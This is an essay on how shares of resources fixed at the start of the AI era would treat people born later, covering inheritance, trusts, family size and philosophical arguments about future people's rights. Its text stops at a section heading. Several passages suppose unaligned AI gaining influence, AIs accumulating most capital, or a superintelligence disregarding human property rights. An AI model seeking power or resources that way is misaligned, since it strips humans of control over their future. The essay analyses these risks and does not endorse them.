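# What people born later are owed when shares of resources are fixed at the start of the AI era

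## What it means to fix shares at a date

Some proposals for a world with very capable artificial intelligence would keep each person's or group's share of the world's resources and influence roughly fixed from a baseline date, when someone records holdings or claims. A share is a fraction of the whole, so a person with a constant share grows richer whenever the total grows. A later-born person is anyone who begins to exist after the baseline date. Such a person has no entry in the record, and what they can come to hold depends on a rule written by people already in it.

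Most people born without property have acquired some by working. Forecasts that shares of wealth will become fixed assume that advanced AI will make this impossible. In *Machine intelligence and capital* (2014), Paul Christiano wrote that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had a small, or at least unpredictable, effect on today's world, but that the distribution shortly after human-level AI arrives might matter for a very long time.

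### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano works on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what people want. His later essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), describes a good outcome as one in which humans keep their share of resources. Suppose that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that unaligned AI, whose goals differ from people's, controls the other 1%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources end up serving ends that humans like.

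The argument for that hope comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which studies games where the players' winnings always add up to one. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as large as the AI and as good at acquiring influence, there are a hundred equal players. Each should expect a hundredth of the total, so the human groups together should expect 99%.

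The argument depends on the phrase "as good at acquiring influence", which the strategy-stealing assumption is meant to justify. This is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying. If an unaligned AI finds a way to make money, an aligned AI can make money the same way for different owners.

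Majorities can copy minorities in this way, but minorities often can't copy majorities. One of Taylor's proofs uses a game in which each player chooses one of *k* actions, and those who chose the most popular action split the prize. A coalition with more than half the players picks one action at random, and all its members play it. An outsider has a 1-in-*k* chance of matching it, so when *k* is large, the outsiders together expect close to nothing, even if they make up nearly half the players. Those outsiders play from the first move, whereas the symmetry argument guarantees nothing to someone who joins later with no stake.

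Christiano treats the assumption as an approximation good enough to reason from, and lists eleven ways it could fail. One of them concerns saving. If an AI with 1% of resources devotes all of them to the long-run future, while humans devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI's 1% competes with 9.9% and ends up as roughly a tenth of the influence. The same arithmetic applies to two humans who start with equal holdings if one saves more than the other. Shares recorded at a baseline date therefore drift unless everyone saves alike or some rule restores them. Joe Carlsmith has since argued that even with alignment solved, good values might lose out to "locust-like" value systems focused on growth and power for their own sake.

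Flexible influence means resources and power, such as money, that people can later use for many different ends. Christiano wants humans to hold this kind of influence because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. He measures it as a fraction of the total because he thinks present decisions barely change which outcomes are possible. Decisions made now speed up or slow down the settlement of space by decades, while astronomical events unfold over millions of millennia. If the total is roughly fixed, then short of causing extinction, people can affect only how much weight each set of preferences gets.

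He defends the same measure in a passage quoted at length in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay written in collaboration with Tom Davidson. He says AI probably raises humans' absolute wealth, much as China's rise makes Americans better off in absolute terms if no conflict follows. But humans still lose something, because they also care about "our fraction of influence over the future." The essay adds in a footnote that it is not totally clear why the fraction should matter more than the total, and guesses that it does because resources are finite, so more influence for one party means less for another.

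A tiny fraction of the reachable universe is an enormous amount by any present standard. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a blog post from January 2026, tells anxious software workers that even if oligarchs capture everything, their worst case is a terraformed moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth. The post is joking, but its point about amounts is serious. Still, the moon would be a gift, and the size of the total doesn't help a person whose share is zero. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) also disputes the premise that having more stops mattering past some level of luxury. It argues that usable energy provides years of life and thought, and that the number of years rises almost in proportion to the resources, so someone with one galaxy dies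 about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand.

Whichever way that dispute goes, preserving the human share doesn't determine which humans hold it. Eight billion people could hold the 99%, or forty could. The holders could be the people alive at the baseline date, kept healthy for ten thousand years, or their great-grandchildren. Wei Dai, commenting under Christiano's essay, complained that people conflate the claim that humans can keep their portion of flexible influence with the claim that keeping it would lead to an acceptable outcome. He pointed out that the second claim also requires the universe and human values to be of a suitable kind. That claim depends on who holds the share too, since an outcome acceptable to forty owners may not be acceptable to anyone born after them.

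Christiano comes closest to this question when he discusses value drift over generations, the second of the eleven ways he lists that strategy-stealing could fail. He calls value drift the most obvious and important way that strategy-stealing has failed historically. His example is a 16th-century noble. If the noble has very specific preferences about the future, it is unclear how he could act on them. If he thinks future generations will be wiser and should get what they want, he only has to wait and make sure civilisation does nothing rash. If his preferences are somewhere in between, he might nudge the culture, or encourage people with a similar genetic disposition to have more children.

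It does not worry him much, mainly because present values are themselves the product of many generations each giving way to the next, and he is inclined to give way in turn. He might well have been born into the next generation himself, and if he thinks himself more right than his ancestors, his descendants may be more right still. He makes an exception for stranger changes, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want. A lesser reason is that he thinks machines may well make most decisions within 60 years, "and so the handover from one generation to the next will be optional."

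A noble could not choose whether to hand over his land. When he died, it went to people with other views, whatever his will said. If machines can go on acting for the original holders, those holders can choose whether to hand over their shares. The idea of paying it forward gives them a reason to be generous, and many might be, but it doesn't set an amount. A later-born person whose elders are unmoved by it has no claim under it.

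### Wealth, votes and unclaimed space

"Resources and influence" covers things that a baseline date would affect very differently. Private wealth already has owners, registers, and laws about gifts and bequests. Fixing shares of it means that whoever owns a millionth of the world's capital on that date keeps a millionth, and a newcomer can get a share only from someone who already has one.

In democracies, a child who reaches voting age gets a vote equal to everyone else's. Every existing vote then counts for slightly less, and this doesn't require existing voters' consent. Fixing political shares at a date would take away this share of influence, which later-born people now receive by default. Political influence also depends on more than votes. Christiano gives the example of a parliament with obscure rules, where manoeuvres can favour one set of values in a way that nobody else can copy,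 and suggests that groups may need to keep the option of setting up a different parliament.

Nobody owns the resources in space, so fixing shares of them at a date would create shares where none existed. *How to Make the Future Better* gives the ability to grab unowned resources within the solar system as one of two reasons why space governance could be important. Proposals for dividing such resources have started to appear, including one in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. With no existing holdings to copy, the result depends on who or what counts as one recipient. James Bennett, in a seminar summary published by the Foresight Institute, cites the international conference that divided up radio bands. It gave each entity one slot, so small nations received large amounts of bandwidth, which they could sell.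 Bennett complains that somebody has to settle "who counts as equal", and that the conference settled it badly.

An equal division by head can also become a division by wealth if people are free to sell their shares. In the *AI 2040* epilogue, as *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* describes it, the wealthy end up controlling space because people can trade their claims on it for assets on Earth. People born later then face a few large owners instead of many small ones.

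*On Owning Galaxies* dismisses all of this as a failure of imagination. It argues that property rights rest on power, and that a superintelligence would have no more reason to honour entries in a government database than the Spanish had to leave the Aztecs their gold. It also argues that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would not preserve whatever distribution happened to exist when it arrived. Scott Alexander, whom the essay names as perhaps holding the view it attacks, replied that AI might instead be aligned the way companies now try to align it, to a published specification that tells it to serve users and obey the law. Government and commerce after AI would then grow out of what exists now, including money. He offers this as one scenario among many, which seems about the right level of confidence. Even if the objection holds and a benevolent AI divides everything afresh, the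 AI will do so on some date, when some people have not yet been born.

### Why have a date at all

Leaving claims to resources open encourages a race for them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a free-for-all in space in which anyone may keep what they can grab and defend. Each party then has a reason to get there first, even if that means using up the energy of whole stars to push its probes closer to the speed of light. Forethought admits that the scale of the waste is unclear, since nobody knows whether a star's energy can be harvested that quickly. Settling everyone's claims would remove the reason to race, provided someone can enforce those claims.

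Dividing resources by headcount invites a different contest, in which groups try to add members before the count. Bennett discusses paying everyone a basic income out of space resources, similar to Alaska's payments from its public natural resources. According to the Foresight Institute summary, the headcount for the initial dividend would have to be instantaneous, or else "exploitative breeding or migration strategies would emerge." For example, a group of 10 in a population of 100 gets 10% of an equal division. If the group doubles before the count and the rest of the population doesn't grow, it gets 20 parts in 110, or about 18%, and the other 90 people's combined share falls from 90% to about 82%.

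However, if people can see the date coming, the scramble moves to the period before it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* argues that if people expect to keep whatever wealth they hold at the cutoff, it is rational for them to take reckless bets, cut corners, and fight any safety measure that might delay a payday. It credits the *AI 2040* supplement with warning that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the crucial years jockeying for position. A date already in the past would prevent both kinds of manoeuvre, but it would leave out everyone born since.

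Closing the list of people entitled to shares at a fixed date excludes children whose parents had them to win a larger share, but it also excludes children whose parents had no such motive. Neither group chose the strategy. Excluding the second group is hard to avoid, because any rule that admits them would require another way to deal with the first.

### Four treatments of later-born people

In a simple example, ten people each hold 10 units of resources at the baseline date, and the total of 100 never changes. Ann, one of the ten, then has three children, and Ben, another, has two. The other eight have none.

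A rule can give the children **nothing**. The ten keep 10 units each and may not pass them on. Hardly anyone proposes this outright, but it can come about by accident. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* suggests making space allocations inalienable, with no sales, no use as collateral and no thousand-year leases, to stop the rich from buying up the poor. If a ban of that kind also covered gifts and bequests, and nothing else went with it, later-born people would be shut out completely. (The essay would also leave most resources unallocated at first, which avoids the result.)

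Under an **inheritance-only rule**, later-born people get only what existing holders give or leave them. Suppose Ann splits her 10 units equally with her three children, and Ben splits his 10 equally with his two. Ann and her children then have 2.5 units each, Ben and his have 3.33, and the other eight still have 10. A child's holding depends on how many siblings they have and on how much, if anything, one parent chooses to give them.

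**Re-division** splits the total again among everyone alive at the later time, so each of the fifteen people gets 6.67 units. Shares fall from 10 to 6.67 because more people are claiming the same total, which is called dilution. The eight childless holders lose a third of what they had, while Ann's household rises from 10 units to 26.7. This is Bennett's breeding strategy, and it works equally well whether or not the mother intends it.

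With a **reserve**, part of the total stays unallocated at the baseline date. If the reserve is 20 units, the ten start with 8 each and the five children can have 4 each.

| Treatment | Each of the eight childless holders | Each of Ann's three children | Ann's household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Inheritance-only | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Re-division | 6.67 | 6.67 | 26.7 |
| Reserve of 20 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

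Humans hold all 100 units in every row, so a measure of the human share alone rates the four treatments the same. They differ in whose holdings provide for a child. Under inheritance-only, the child's share comes entirely from the parents, while under re-division it comes from everyone. A reserve also draws on everyone but caps the amount in advance, so the childless holders never drop below 8 units however many children Ann has.

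The cap is also the reserve's weakness, because someone has to guess the number of births. For five children to get the same as the original ten people, the reserve would have to be a third of the total, which gives everyone 6.67 units. That matches the outcome of re-division, except that nobody has to give up part of an initial 10 units. If ten children arrive instead of five, the same reserve yields 3.33 units each, half of what the original holders have. Releasing the reserve in stages would leave room to correct the guess. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue*, the *AI 2040* supplement floats distributing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. One commenter's first thought was that people would clone themselves to win the later rounds. If the rounds are divided by headcount, each needs a new count and therefore its own baseline date.

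## Inheritance and dynastic holdings when work no longer pays

Under an inheritance-only rule, what a child receives depends on what its parents own and how they divide it. Parents' wealth already matters a great deal, but a child who inherits nothing can still grow up, earn a wage and save part of it. The case that this route will close rests on four premises:

1. AI does all the work, so wages no longer lift anyone above the rank they were born into.
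2. Everyone's AI gives equally good investment advice, so all fortunes grow at the same rate.
3. People who own property before the change still own it afterwards.
4. Governments don't redistribute much of it.

If all four conditions hold, every fortune keeps its share of total wealth as that total grows. A newborn can then get a share only through gifts and bequests, which for most people come from a parent.

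Scott Alexander sets out much the same argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, his reply to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. In that essay's best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway. Everyone lives well, but children "live their lives in the shadow of their parents", and people are important only because of something they or someone close to them did before AI arrived. For example, an uncle may have worked at OpenAI. Alexander and others doubt that things will go this way, but several of their doubts, if correct, imply that a newborn would be worse off than the original argument suggests.

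### Whether wages stop mattering

Owning capital has never been enough, by itself, to keep a share of the world economy. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) roughly estimates that someone with 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to workers as wages. That person's influence shrinks unless they also capture a share of everyone's wages. Machines that replace workers close the gap, since the owner of 1% of the capital then owns about 1% of the machines doing the work and collects the income they produce.

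*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that inequality from accumulated capital has tended to correct itself. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Similarly, as the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less, while workers, who now have plenty of equipment, earn more. Owners of capital have usually received between 20 and 40% of income in developed countries, and the rest has gone to wages. Once robots can swing the hammers, extra capital stays useful however much of it there is, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

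The same change would break the main way wealth now passes from old to young, which is through wages rather than inheritance. Young workers save part of their wages and own a good deal of capital by retirement. That capital makes the next generation of workers more productive and raises their wages, so they can save in turn. If capital no longer raises anyone's wages, the young start with only what their elders give them.

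Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that producing the things people value doesn't require labour. People might still have jobs, and both allow that wages might even be very high in absolute terms. A newborn could grow up to earn a comfortable living and still never gain a noticeable share of total resources, because the wage would be so small next to the income from capital.

Brian Albrecht, who writes the newsletter Economic Forces, thinks it is extreme to predict that labour's share of income will fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that this can happen in only two ways. Either machines become perfect substitutes for people, leaving humans no comparative advantage in any task, or capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if investors, however much has already been accumulated, still earn enough to cover the value their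 machines lose each year plus the 3 to 5% he estimates savers want for waiting. A shortage of land could push returns below that level, as could progress in AI, because chips lose value quickly when newer ones make them obsolete. He finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, perhaps even to 70%, and then stop.

Suppose he is right and wages settle at 30% of all income, half their current share of roughly 60%. If everyone earned the same wage, a person with no inheritance would have 30% of the average income, compared with about 60% today. A poor child could still get richer by saving, but would start further behind and have less to save. So the first premise can be false as stated while most of what it implies for that child remains true.

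Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described another possible source of wages in a 2026 interview with Patel. Some goods are worth more because a human helped make them. In one of his experiments, people named the price they would actually pay for an art print. They would pay much more for a sole copy if a person had made it than if an AI had. With 500 copies, the price of the human's print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI's print stayed the same. Imas infers that buyers had been paying for a connection with the artist. By the same logic, a doctor might still earn money by delivering diagnoses in person after machines have taken over the paperwork.

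Trammell, who was also in the interview, expects this kind of work to stay a negligible part of the economy. He imagines a Mongolian of the distant past predicting that once horses, yurts and yoghurt became abundant, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy. Trammell concedes that it could go either way, and Imas says nobody has collected the data that would settle it. If Imas's sector turned out to be large, it would matter a good deal to people born later, because they could work in it without inheriting anything. But their pay would come mostly from people with capital, so it would depend on how much of their income those people chose to spend on human company and skill.

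### Whether fortunes grow alike

The second premise, which would freeze shares in place, is probably false. According to Trammell and Patel, income inequality in a fully automated economy would settle at a fixed, high level if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. They suggest a Gini index of 0.95 as an illustration, on a scale from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it. The index for income in the United States before redistribution is now 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

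They expect saving rates and returns to differ between rich and poor, which would push inequality higher still. Rich people have historically saved more of their income than poor people. Large investors also get into deals that small ones can't, and such deals are becoming more important as private firms' share of US corporate capital grows, from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. AI might narrow the difference in returns, for example by helping outsiders judge what a private firm is worth or by making it easier to pool small savings, but they doubt the difference would vanish.

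Small differences in saving add up over the periods that proposals for fixed shares cover. Two families might start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. If one reinvests all its returns and the other spends a tenth of them, their fortunes grow at 10% and 9%. After a century the first family is about two and a half times as rich as the second, and after five centuries nearly a hundred times. Christiano expects this sort of drift to end only when extremely patient investors own the great majority of resources, and shares might then stay fixed.

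Because some families save more than others, a child born in the fifth century after the baseline date would find families ranked differently than they were on that date. This would do little for a child whose family has nothing, since thrift only moves shares among people who have something to save.

A public payment would give everyone something to save. Alexander supposes a basic income of $50,000 a year and a thousandfold return in a single year, which he thinks might happen early on. Someone who invests half the payment has $25 million at the start of the second year, while a friend who spends it all has only that year's $50,000. But compounding also favours people who start earlier. Alexander imagines a world a thousand years later with 8 billion immortal people from before the change and 92 billion born since. Each of the 8 billion, however poor at the start, has had a thousand years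 of compound returns. He therefore suggests that the inequality worth worrying about may be between generations rather than between today's rich and poor.

The size of that gap depends heavily on his payment staying at $50,000 while investments multiply. If the payment and savings both grew at the same rate as the economy, a person who had saved a thousand annual payments would hold about a thousand times as much as someone who had saved one. Being born first would still be an enormous advantage, but it would grow by the same amount each year instead of compounding.

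### Who owns the capital, and who taxes it

The third premise, that property claims survive, implicitly assumes that the owners are human. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay argued that AIs are more likely to end up with the capital. On this argument, rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and ordinary investors can't buy some of everything because they don't know what there is to buy. AIs will be better informed, so the human share falls to roughly zero. If AIs are allowed to own property, differences in saving would also shift capital toward them, as in Christiano's example of an AI that puts everything into the long-run future.

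Christiano had raised a similar worry in 2014, that the transition could pass a large part of the world's influence to machines with alien values. The children of the rich and the poor would then start out equal, because nobody would have anything to leave them. The same would be true if a superintelligence ignored human property rights.

Alexander also considers a kinder way for property to lose its meaning, in which superintelligences are so well aligned that they equalize everyone's holdings, perhaps after letting the wealthy enjoy their status for a generation or two. He is not optimistic, because an AI company would have to tell its AI to follow the AI's own moral judgment instead of the company's instructions, and it is hard to see why any company would. Governments would likewise want an AI that obeys them.

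Alexander is more hopeful about ordinary taxation, because voters who oppose a wealth tax while growth depends on capitalists may be less generous towards immortal plutocrats who no longer do anything. If taxes pushed the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate, old fortunes would shrink as a share of total wealth. He says this would eventually produce equality, which seems right only if the revenue reaches people without fortunes, including those born after the tax began.

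The essay he is answering gives a reason governments might not do this. States have needed educated and fairly independent citizens to be rich, and those citizens have used their position to demand a share. A state that gets its wealth from AI doesn't need them. Christiano's earlier post adds the odder possibility that machine intelligences might win political representation. If 1% of them shared the values of someone who owned 1% of the world, he saw no particular reason to expect politics to reduce the weight of those values.

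Trammell and Patel think that redistribution gets easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasts, because society no longer needs large rewards to make people work hard, and people already regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But capital can leave. They imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor sends all new investment to the other. At returns of 5%, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. At returns of 100%, this takes a year. Capital might also move to international waters or to space, where no country could tax it.

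Even a generous government usually favours its own citizens, so place of birth matters more. Poor countries have been catching up for about 75 years by importing equipment and putting underused labour to work with it. Once labour is worth little, Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. A child born in a country with little capital would then have neither rich parents nor a rich state to support them.

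### The arithmetic of heirs

If the premises do hold and shares stay fixed, then according to Trammell and Patel, the distribution of wealth among the children of a generation will depend on how much wealth their parents have per child and what fraction of it they pass on. Parents also pass on knowledge, culture and genes, which affect earnings now but will hardly matter under those conditions.

The number of children in a family affects how much each inherits, and the effect compounds with each generation. Suppose every adult starts with 1 unit of wealth, everyone marries someone with equal holdings, and couples divide everything equally among their children. An only child inherits 2 units, marries another only child with 2, and the couple leaves 4 to their own only child. In a family with three children, each inherits two-thirds of a unit, marries someone with the same amount, and the couple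 leaves four-ninths to each of their three children. In general, if each couple has *k* children, each person holds (2/*k*)ⁿ units after *n* generations.

| Generation | One child per couple | Two children | Three children, equal division | Three children, one heir | The heir's siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.44 | 4 | 0 |
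| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.30 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 0.20 | 16 | 0 |

By the fourth generation, a person from the one-child families has 16 units and a person from the three-child families has about 0.2, a ratio of 81. This happens even though nobody has saved more, invested better or worked harder. Each set of families may still own the same total as at the start, spread over fewer people in one case and more in the other. These units are shares, so a person's absolute wealth can grow even as their share shrinks. If the economy grows a hundredfold over the four generations, the people with 0.2 units are about 20 times as rich as their great-great-grandparents were.

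The figures depend on people marrying others with equal holdings. If an only child with 2 units marries one of three siblings with 0.67 each, their household has 2.67 units, and the difference between the two families begins to average out. Alexander describes fortunes breaking up faster, with four children each getting a quarter and their children each getting a sixteenth. This requires the heirs to marry people who bring nothing. If they marry people with equal holdings, having four children only halves the holding per person in each generation.

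A family can also offset the division of its wealth among heirs by getting richer. If generations are 30 years apart and each family has three children, its wealth has to grow about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the economy to keep the share per head from falling. That isn't much, given the differences in saving and returns described above. Families who save hard and invest well could keep up, but families who spend more would see their share per head shrink through both division and spending.

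Family size also has to be weighed against families' starting holdings, which are now so unequal that even four generations of differences in family size could leave a large gap. According to Trammell and Patel's figures for public stocks, the wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% and the bottom half own 1%. The average household in the top group therefore owns 54 times the overall average, and the average household in the bottom half owns a fiftieth of it, a ratio of 2,700. If the top families had three children in every generation and the bottom families had only one, a descendant of the top group would still own about 33 times as much as a descendant of the bottom half after four generations.

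Automation would probably favour stocks over other forms of wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Among the poorer half, a house typically makes up about half of what they own, and Trammell and Patel think cheap houses will gain almost nothing from automation. So many children would inherit a home whose share of the world's wealth was falling, and others would inherit nothing.

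Parents can choose not to divide their holdings equally. If each three-child couple leaves everything to one heir, and heirs marry heirs, the chosen child inherits as much as an only child would and has 16 units by the fourth generation. Suppose the experiment starts with 32 people, and the siblings who inherit nothing marry each other and also have three children per couple. The fourth generation then has 162 people, and two of them own everything, whereas equal division would have given each person about 0.2 units.

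Alexander considers the opposite extreme, in which rich people use artificial wombs and robot nannies to have thousands or even millions of children. He doubts this would break up fortunes in general, because only some of the rich would split theirs thousands of ways. But it could change who the later-born people are. He thinks that if a few thousand owners settled the galaxy and peopled it with their descendants, after a few millennia those descendants would vastly outnumber the poor left on Earth, and inequality among people as a whole might be very low. Each newborn would still depend on a founder's generosity, with millions depending on the same founder.

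### When the holders do not die

All of this assumes that parents die. Someone who lives for a very long time can keep the money.

If people live longer but still die, their children inherit later. A person whose parents had them at 30 and lived to 90 inherits at 60. If the parents live to 300, the heir is 270. By then ten generations of the family can be alive at once, with the oldest holding the whole estate. Trammell and Patel remark that a person might end up orders of magnitude richer in the last two or three decades of life than at any time before. They add that parents who foresaw this would probably start to give much larger sums while still alive. That seems a fair guess about many parents, but their children would then depend on their decision to give, whereas a death ensures that somebody inherits.

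If nobody dies, holdings pass to later generations only as gifts. In the earlier example, each couple has 2 units and two children, so ordinary inheritance gives everyone 1 unit in every generation. If nobody dies and each couple instead gives a tenth of what it has to its children, each child gets 0.1 units, each grandchild gets 0.01, and each great-great-grandchild gets 0.0001, while the founders keep 0.9 each. If couples give away half, each great-great-grandchild gets about 0.06. The founders could give directly to their great-great-grandchildren, or give again every century, but their descendants can't make them do so.

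If holders never die and each gives away a tenth of their wealth, the founders have 9,000 times as much as their own descendants four generations later, a far larger gap than the ratio of 81 between small and large families. The claim that a newborn's wealth will be decided by its family therefore needs amending. A child of the richest family on Earth could be poorer than a stranger who was merely comfortable on the baseline date, if the family gave the child little.

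Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that around half of the money people leave is left over only because they died sooner than they had planned for. Holders who expect to live indefinitely, and do, would leave no such remainder. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. They argue that people care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax discourages saving less than other taxes on capital would. This is a good argument when people die, but if owners live indefinitely, inheritance taxes lose their base, and a government that wants to reach those fortunes has to tax living owners or the gifts they make.

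Death also used to force owners to find a successor. Christiano gives this as one reason shares of influence have not lasted, because someone has to manage the resources after the owner dies, and it is hard to find a manager who wants exactly what the owner wanted. A machine built to share its owner's values could do the job indefinitely, as could its copies. Christiano is writing about which values control resources, not which people do, so on his account a fortune could keep its share forever without an heir. An owner devoted to a church or a political cause might well prefer the machine to a daughter who no longer shared that devotion.

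### Trusts and the old limits on them

Trammell and Patel give two reasons why family fortunes have often failed to last. Heirs have periodically spent them. New firms have also created new fortunes, which went in large part to founders and early employees and only partly to people who were already rich. New firms stop having this effect once the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. Heirs could still spend their fortunes, but the loss would be permanent because neither they nor their children could earn the money back by working. The historical record of how long families stayed rich is therefore a poor guide to whether fortunes would last now. Those families lived in economies with wages, so any study of them includes sources of turnover that the argument assumes are gone.

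Owners who foresee this have a strong motive to stop their heirs from spending, and a trust is the usual way to do it. The trustee holds and manages the assets under the founder's written terms, and the beneficiaries get only what those terms allow. Trammell and Patel say it has already become somewhat easier to set up complex family trusts that keep descendants from spending their inheritance quickly. They expect AI to make such commitments firmer, since it may be much easier to bind an AI to a policy than to bind a person.

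A perpetual trust can benefit people not yet born. A grandmother's trust can protect her grandchild from a father who would have spent everything, and when wages are no longer useful, the grandchild might have no other protection. But the grandchild receives only an income. The founder, or an AI following the founder's terms, decides how the capital is invested and what it supports. A family could hold 1% of the world's resources for a thousand years while no living member had the flexible influence that is supposed to make a share worth preserving. The terms that stop heirs from squandering the fortune also stop them from giving any of it to children outside the family.

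Similar arrangements have existed before. A fee tail kept land passing down a line of descent, whatever the current holder wanted to do with it. Most of the western world abolished fee tails between one and two centuries ago. English common law also developed the rule against perpetuities, which limits how far ahead an owner can tie up property. In its classic form, a future interest is valid only if it is certain to vest or fail within 21 years after the death of someone alive when the interest was created. An interest vests, roughly, when an identifiable person gains a settled right to the property. An owner could therefore provide for a living child's lifetime and a grandchild's years as a minor, but could not keep choosing among descendants for ever. Some American states have since abolished or greatly relaxed the rule, and a family trust there can be perpetual.

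US law requires foundations, which hold money for a charitable purpose, to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If investments return 5%, that roughly stops a foundation from growing. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher, so a foundation could meet the requirement and still grow almost as fast as if it spent nothing. They also raise the idea of a minimum spending rule for individuals, to stop heavy savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's.

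Long lives would weaken the rule against perpetuities even where it survives. Its time limit runs from the death of a person who was alive when the owner made the arrangement, and it works because such people die within a century or so. If one of them lived for ten thousand years, the terms could bind every descendant born in that time and for 21 years afterwards.

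## Whether people not yet born can have a claim

A great-granddaughter who gets nothing from a founder's trust or from her immortal grandparents has had bad luck, but she has a complaint only if somebody owed her something. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, defined a right as a claim to something and against someone, which legal rules or moral principles require others to recognise. Not every duty matches such a claim. A caretaker may have a duty to look after the Taj Mahal, but doesn't owe that duty to the building. Existing holders might likewise have good reasons to provide for later-born people, such as kindness or family feeling, and still owe them nothing.

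If people born later have claims, they can demand a share from holders who would rather keep it. Otherwise, any holder who gives them something is being generous, and those who inherit nothing are owed no justification for a rule that passes shares on only through inheritance.

### The argument from non-existence

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. A claim needs somebody to hold it.
2. Later-born people do not exist on the baseline date.
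3. So they hold no claims on that date.
4. Only claims that somebody already holds can limit what people may do.
5. So people who divide everything among themselves on that date violate nobody else's claim.

The economist Wilfred Beckerman defends the first three steps. In a passage quoted in the Mises Review, he imagines telling someone that X has a fantastic collection of CDs and then admitting that X doesn't exist. He thinks unborn people can't have rights for the same reason they can't have two legs or a taste for Mozart. Project Syndicate's *The Myth of Inter-generational Justice* gives the same argument but adds that people still face moral constraints on policies that affect future generations. So someone who denies that unborn people have rights can still want latecomers to get something. But an interest is easier to outweigh when no right protects it, and someone who holds a galaxy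 could weigh a later child's interest in it against his own interest in keeping it.

Others reach the same conclusion from the view that rights protect the capacity to choose. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, explain that libertarians have traditionally held this view. On this choice theory, only beings who can make choices at a given time have rights at that time, so the unborn, the dead and young children have none. A person born after the baseline date would have no claim on anyone until she was old enough to make choices.

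Feinberg holds the rival view that the beings who can have rights are those who have, or can have, interests. He points out that babies have legal rights, which guardians and lawyers assert for them, although a baby can't understand a right or start a lawsuit. Steiner and Vallentyne object that if rights protect interests, other people would be allowed to force an adult to stop smoking for his own good, which few libertarians could accept. They also describe a hybrid theory, in which a person's choices come first and her interests count where she has made no relevant choice. The hybrid seems better than either simpler theory because it gives babies rights without letting anyone overrule adults' choices. It also allows future people to have rights.

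That still doesn't make anyone exist on the baseline date, so the more effective reply is to reject step 4. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. In his earlier paper *The Further Future*, a man-trap he left on his land maims a five-year-old ten years later. Steiner and Vallentyne's version is a time-bomb that will certainly kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow. She has no rights when the bomber sets the timer, but by the time the bomb goes off she has a right not to be killed. Steiner and Vallentyne call the matter complex and leave it open, but they admit that the case poses some difficulty for the choice theory.

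The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* replies that future people will have rights, that their interests at that time will determine which rights they have, and that present acts can affect those interests. This reply does not require anyone to hold a right before she exists. Feinberg accordingly treats the rights of future generations as conditional on their coming into existence. He describes a similar condition in life insurance, where the insurer's duty to pay is conditional until the customer dies, at which point payment is due immediately.

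Elliot (1989), in *The Rights of Future People*, treats the existence of a right as separate from the existence of the person who holds it, so the right limits what people may do now, whoever the future people turn out to be. Elliot also rejects the view that future people can have rights only to what is available when they are born. If that view were correct, the current holders of resources could defeat every later claim by allocating the last asset the day before the first of those people was born.

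The fact that nobody knows who the later-born people will be also doesn't help the sceptic. Parfit gives the example of a careless archer who shoots into a distant wood and wounds someone. If the archer should have known that there might be people in the wood, his inability to name the victim in advance is no excuse.

Still, the glass and the bomb injure people, whereas an allocation rule leaves them without something. A person could have a right not to be maimed without having a right to a millionth of the solar system. The sceptic Narveson, in *Duties to, and Rights of, Future Generations*, attacks the widespread belief that resources belong to people in the future just as much as to people now. The examples of delayed injury show that being born late doesn't rule out a claim, but they don't establish that belief.

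### Why nobody seems worse off

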